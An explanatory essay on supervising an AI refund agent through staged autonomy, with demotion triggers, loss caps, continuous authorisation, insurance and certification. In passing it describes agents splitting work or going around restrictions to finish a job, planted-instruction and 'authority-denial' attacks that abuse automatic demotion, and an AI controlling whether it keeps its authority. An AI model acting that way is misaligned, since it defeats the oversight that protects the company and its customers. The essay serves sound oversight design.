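The refund company can easily supervise two requests a month to open payment records. It also handles about 30,000 ordinary requests a month, with a clerk approving every payment. It can't sensibly end that review overnight, so it has to reduce it in stages and decide before each stage what would make it bring the review back.

### Putting the grant in writing

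An agent's settings show what it can do, but not why anyone thought that was safe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, recommends that institutions write down their conclusion about any high-risk deployment, including the evidence, its limitations and the person accountable for the decision. The refund company's record might look like this.

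| What the grant fixes | The refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refunds on orders up to 30 days old, except disputes |
| Permissions | Up to $200, to the original card; no access to payment records |
| Supervision | A clerk reviews every payment the same day |
| Version | The dated model, instructions, tools and copy of the memory |
| Evidence | Results on the last 2,000 requests |
| Known gaps | Clerks handled all gift-card orders during the trial |
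| Who answers for it | The head of customer service, who can also stop the agent |
| End | After 90 days, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The known gaps are easy to leave out, but they will probably be the most useful entry later. After three months, everyone may have forgotten that the agent's good record includes no gift-card orders. AIUC also wants independent staff to carry out the review. In a small company, that could mean someone whose targets don't depend on spending less on clerks.

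### Evidence for each step

After writing the grant, the company can take the agent through four steps. Software moves the agent down as soon as a listed event occurs, but only a named person can move it up.

| Step | Evidence for moving up | Event that moves it down | Who approves the move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel: clerks decide every request, and the agent's decisions have no effect | At most 12 errors in 2,000 requests, and no more than the clerks make | None, but repeated failure ends the trial | Head of customer service |
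| With approval: a clerk releases each payment | The same error standard, and 15,000 requests without a severe error | More than 12 errors in 2,000, or an attempt to get round a restriction | Head of customer service, after an engineer has tested the limits on losses |
| With review afterwards: a clerk checks every payment the same day | 30 more days at the same standard, including 300 clean requests of each kind | The same events, or any severe error | Head of customer service and finance director |
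| By sample: a clerk checks 100 payments a day | No further step; the grant comes up for renewal | Five errors in 200 sampled payments, or any severe error | Not applicable |

An agent that passed every test at the first attempt would reach the last step in about seven weeks.

When the agent and a clerk disagree during the parallel run, a third person should decide who was right without knowing which decision was whose. Otherwise the company would count the clerks' mistakes against the agent. The parallel run puts no customer at risk, but the company also doesn't learn how customers would respond to the agent's decisions.

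Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. This is a reason to keep the approval step even after good test results.

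At the approval step, the company should count errors in what the agent proposed. If it counts only errors that reached customers, the clerk's corrections will make the agent look better than it is.

Once a clerk reviews payments only after they are made, the agent can do harm before anyone looks, so the company needs to already have limits on how much a single error can cost. Without those limits, it would need 1.5 million requests with no severe errors, rather than 15,000.

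Different kinds of request can be at different steps, as with a trainee doctor's procedures.

### Why demotion should be automatic

Suppose the agent's error rate jumps from 0.5% to 3% on a Monday. It now makes 30 errors a day instead of five, which costs an extra $5,000 a day. If the managers don't meet to discuss the problem until Friday, the delay costs about $20,000.

The trigger of five errors in 200 sampled payments would have a 72% chance of detecting this change within two days. If the company applies the trigger to each successive block of 200, an agent whose error rate is still 0.5% would set it off by chance about once every 18 months. A needless demotion costs up to $2,000 a day in review, and the company can reverse it after finding the cause.

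The manager who approved an agent's autonomy may also struggle to judge whether that was a mistake. She may have promised savings, and she can easily explain away one bad day. If a rule withdraws the autonomy automatically, she has to argue for restoring it rather than for keeping it.

Demoting an agent works only if the new arrangement is safer. A clerk who catches 14% of errors provides little protection, so the company should also narrow the agent's permissions, for example by lowering its limit from $200 to $30.

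*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a design that also makes promotion slow and demotion immediate. Every agent starts with read-only access, whatever its test results. To move up, it must keep its score above a threshold throughout a window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a floor or the system detects an attempt to plant instructions. Operators can also block every tool, typically within seconds.

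AWS reports no results for this design, and 50 actions is a very short record. By the rule of three, 50 actions without an error show only that the error rate is below about 6%, while the refund company's limit is 1%.

Attackers can also exploit automatic demotion. In AWS's design, a single match with a known attack phrase blocks the action and lowers the agent's score. Someone who put such phrases in a few dozen refund requests might send the whole queue back to the clerks. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and suggests requiring more evidence when a warning is ambiguous. The company could also demote the agent only for the affected kind of request. It should still stop the agent completely after a confirmed leak.

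### Permission that depends on current evidence

Shajari's November 2026 proposal for continuous authorisation goes beyond a list of triggers. A person sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Software then works out what the current evidence supports within that ceiling, and recalculates when something relevant changes.

Under the proposal, evidence can be valid without applying to current conditions. A trading agent's test results from a calm market are still valid during a crash, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. Similarly, the refund agent's October record might not apply in the week after Christmas, even though nobody has changed the agent.

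Each change in the agent's authority also gets a new version number. Before an action takes effect, software checks that the number hasn't changed since the action was approved. Suppose the refund company approves a payment at two o'clock, demotes the agent at half past, and is due to send the payment at three. Without the check, the payment would go out under permission the agent no longer has.

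Shajari tested the mechanism in one trading prototype with a simulated broker. When market conditions moved outside those tested, the software cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed its permission to trade live. It restored both when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The software blocked an order approved under the old authority from reaching the broker.

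The design is promising, but so far it has had only a small demonstration. The tests show that the software can cut and restore authority when given correct information about what has changed. Shajari did not test increasing an agent's authority in steps as its record grows, which is what the refund company most wants to do. The tests also did not include a real broker, a system for noticing bad behaviour, or a comparison with a well-built alternative.

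### Expiry and testing again

A trigger works only if a person or software notices the event. A company may not notice that fraudsters have slowly learned what the agent accepts, or that the manager responsible for it has left. An end date on the agent's autonomy makes the company review it even when nothing seems wrong.

If nobody renews the grant, the agent should return to the approval step. The delay will annoy people, which gives the manager a reason to renew promptly. She should have to attach recent results, or she will start renewing without checking them. Ninety days suits a company with 1,000 requests a day, but an agent that handles ten a day would give her only 900 new requests to judge it by.

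A change to the agent should prompt a review of its autonomy before the grant's end date. How much of the agent's earlier track record still counts depends on what changed.

| Change | What still counts | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Evidence about tools, permissions and limits | All of its decisions, starting with a parallel run |
| Memory | The record of any earlier copy the company can restore | 2,000 past requests with the new memory, including variations on remembered cases |
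| Tools or permissions | Results on tasks the change can't affect | Forbidden requests against every restriction, and the largest possible loss |
| Instructions | Evidence about tools and limits | 2,000 past requests, some of them reworded |

In AWS's design, changing the agent's instructions, configuration or tools automatically starts a set of tests, and one unauthorised tool call in the simulated attacks blocks the release. If safety later drops in live use, the system narrows the agent's permissions and restores its last stable version. A company that rents its model can restore that version only while the developer still offers the old model.

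Shajari separates the decision whether to start using a changed agent from the decision about what it may do. A new model may be better at refunds and worth adopting, but the company should still review its first payments.

### Limits in place of evidence

The refund company can't show that its agent makes fewer than two severe errors per million requests, but it can make those errors less severe.

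Giving the agent an account without access to payment records removes most of the risk of a leak. Suppose the worst remaining error is a bulk refund. When the company recalls a product, the agent can refund thousands of orders with one instruction, and a wrong instruction could cost $1,000,000. The company therefore sets its payment software to reject any instruction above $10,000 unless a manager approves it.

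The company had allotted $1 per request to severe errors and first assumed that a clerk catches half of them. The tolerable rate *q* is therefore 2 ÷ *S*, where *S* is the cost of a severe error in dollars. By the rule of three:

**clean requests needed = 3 ÷ *q* = 1.5 × *S***

At $1,000,000, the tolerable failure rate is 2 in a million, so the company needs 1.5 million clean requests, which would take four years. At $10,000, the tolerable rate is 2 in 10,000, so it needs 15,000 clean requests, which would take 15 days.

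Capping the loss from each error doesn't make the agent more reliable, but the company can tolerate a hundred times as many of these errors because each costs at most a hundredth as much. The cap can also keep a single error from bankrupting the company, a risk that average losses don't show. A company with $500,000 in the bank can survive a loss of $10,000.

Other limits work in the same way. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes that the error has the whole $1 allowance.

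| Limit | Error | Cost before | Cost after | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager releases any instruction above $10,000 | Wrong bulk refund | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 15,000 (15 days) |
| A nightly backup that the agent can't touch | Deleted order database | $1,000,000 | $20,000 to restore | 30,000 (30 days) |
| Access only to the current customer's record | Leak of 5,000 customers' records | $1,000,000 | $200 for one customer | 300 (under a day) |
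| A 24-hour hold, with a check that cancels nine in ten wrong payments | Wrong bulk refund | $1,000,000 | $100,000 on average | 150,000 (150 days) |

Limiting an agent's access has the largest effect here because errors that would otherwise be severe become routine. A backup makes the damage reversible only if someone has practised restoring it.

Delay is the weakest of these limits. It helps only if someone uses the time to check, and one wrong payment in ten still gets through and costs $1,000,000. Delay lowers the average loss but not the worst one, so the company could still go bankrupt.

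If several kinds of severe error remain, the $1 has to cover all of them. If it is split equally among three kinds, each kind needs three times as many clean requests, though the same requests can count towards all three.

### Losses that a cap misses

The agent's 40 wrong refunds for late returns cost $8,000 over five days. None was above $200, so a $10,000 cap on each instruction would not have stopped any of them.

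An agent could also cause as large a loss as before by splitting the work. If it can't issue all the refunds for a recalled product with one instruction, it might send 100 instructions of $10,000 each. It wouldn't need bad intentions to do this, since agents have gone around restrictions just to finish a job.

The company therefore needs a cap on the total as well. Suppose ordinary refunds come to $50,000 a day and software stops all payments at $60,000. About $10,000 of wrong payments could still go out on a normal day, so

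**worst loss = wrong payments that fit under the cap each day × days until someone notices**

If the company checks its accounts weekly instead of daily, the worst loss is $70,000, and the company needs 105,000 clean requests rather than 15,000.

Running more copies of the agent also multiplies the possible loss. Twenty copies, each with its own $10,000 allowance, could lose $200,000 in a day if they share a fault. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the budget can only shrink when one agent hands work to another. The refund company could give all 20 copies one shared budget.

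Tripathi and colleagues point out that an agent can stay within its budget, spend all of it and produce nothing. Once spending becomes substantial, their system makes the agent save a draft or partial result before doing anything else. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, while the agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks.

A spending cap does nothing for customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses. An agent that refused everybody would never reach the cap.

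### What insurance adds

The refund company itself will probably be held responsible for its agent's mistakes. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. The tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its own website.

The company may recover little from the model's developer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If the refund company pays $2,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most $24,000 of a $1,000,000 loss under such a cap.

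Insurance could cover the rest, but it doesn't make the agent fail less often. If an insurer pays everything above $10,000, a $1,000,000 error still does $1,000,000 of harm. The company's rule should use the full $1,000,000, for the same reason that it should include customers' losses. Insurance can still keep the company out of bankruptcy and make sure customers get paid.

Many companies may not know whether they have this cover. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. According to Rosanes, it found that more than 90% of that exposure may come from ordinary policies that insurers never designed for agents. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it benefits if companies think their ordinary policies are inadequate.

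Insurers are now settling the question in different ways. Since January 2026, a standard form has let them write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Rosanes also cites research by the broker Willis, which found that over the previous year professional liability insurers had gone from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading and that most clients hadn't checked their policies. John Doyle, who heads the broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

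*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. But most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can lose money using access its owner gave it. The 40 late refunds involved no attacker and no stolen password, so a cyber policy may well not cover them. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that work as designed, and for failures in which one model causes losses at many companies at once. Such failures are especially dangerous for an insurer because the claims arrive together.

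Insurers also influence how companies set up their agents. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, they look at how much access an agent has, what safeguards apply before high-impact actions, and whether the company can detect abnormal behaviour. A refund company with narrow permissions and a tested cap would do well on these criteria. But insurers have few past claims to learn from, so a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

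AIUC ties its insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1, which requires an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC wrote the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the firm would itself lose money if certified agents failed. This is a fair point, but a company that relies on a certificate should still check that it covers the agent version, tools and data the company uses.

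### A deposit that pays out by rule

Hua and colleagues propose a form of insurance that doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement. The agent's provider makes promises that a computer can check, such as "no payment above $200", and places a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed conditions. Software records the agent's tool calls and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the log.

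A customer who thinks the agent broke a promise posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then applies the rule to the log. If the agent broke the promise, the customer receives a fixed payment and gets the bond back. The customer also wins if the provider can't produce a matching log within three days.

Across three benchmarks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the runs without violations. When the researchers had agents record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%.

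Those averages overstate how well the system would work for a refund company. Of the 709 runs with violations, 427 came from a benchmark of planted attacks, where the system detected more than 90% of them. On customer-service tasks it detected only 18%, or 60% with the better records. The correct answers for those tasks came from a majority vote of three AI models, which agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

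False alarms also affect how large the bond must be. If they occurred in 7.4% of groundless claims, a dishonest customer who claimed on every refund would win about one time in 14. With a $200 payout, the bond would have to be at least $16 to make this unprofitable.

The scheme can't settle whether a customer had a good reason for a late return, because no fixed rule can determine that. It also depends on the provider having installed the recording software properly. A dishonest provider could provoke violations in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real customers could claim. For promises about amounts and destinations, though, customers would get an answer much faster than through a lawsuit.

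### What companies allow

VentureBeat also asked whether organisations let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% did.

The August figure includes plans as well as current practice. Only 32% already allowed such changes, and they limited this to particular low-risk agents or changes, while 24% were working towards allowing them. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

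The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Plumb notes that the August group contained more people with the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%.

A real change of 19 points in one month would be surprising. In the same surveys, use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over that month, which suggests that the two groups surveyed may have differed. The figures are better evidence that companies disagree about unreviewed changes than that they are losing confidence in agents, and they don't show whether the cautious or the bold companies are right.

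### Should any limit be permanent?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents should never be built, because the risks to people increase as people give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

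The strongest support for their view is how the required record grows with the cap on losses. Each extra dollar of possible loss requires another 1.5 clean requests, so an agent with no limit on the damage it could do would need an infinitely long record, which nobody can collect.

The first argument for extending autonomy as evidence grows is that waiting causes harm. If Waymo's figures hold, insisting on human drivers means more injuries. Always requiring human approval may also give little protection in practice, as when Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands. And a permanent ban is justified only if no future agent or safeguard could ever be good enough, which is a strong assumption when both are changing every few months.

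Mitchell and her co-authors disagree with this view less than they first appear to. In Shajari's scheme, for example, good evidence can increase an agent's authority only up to a ceiling that only an authorised person can raise. An agent under such a ceiling isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should remove the ceiling.

A different argument is that people should keep making some decisions however reliable AI becomes. This argument hardly applies to tasks like driving a car, but it matters a great deal for decisions about how to govern a society.

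The best case for handing over such decisions is that people also govern badly, and that a better decision-maker could prevent wars or famines. The best case against is that people who live under a decision should be able to question whoever made it and remove them from power. This applies to an AI even if it never makes mistakes. If people gave an AI the power to decide whether it kept its authority, they might never be able to demote it.

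Governing a task can be hard to keep separate from completing it. Even if an agent applied the refund company's 30-day rule without error, people at the company would still have to decide whether 30 days was fair. If they left every exception to the agent, its decisions would gradually become company policy, though nobody had chosen it.
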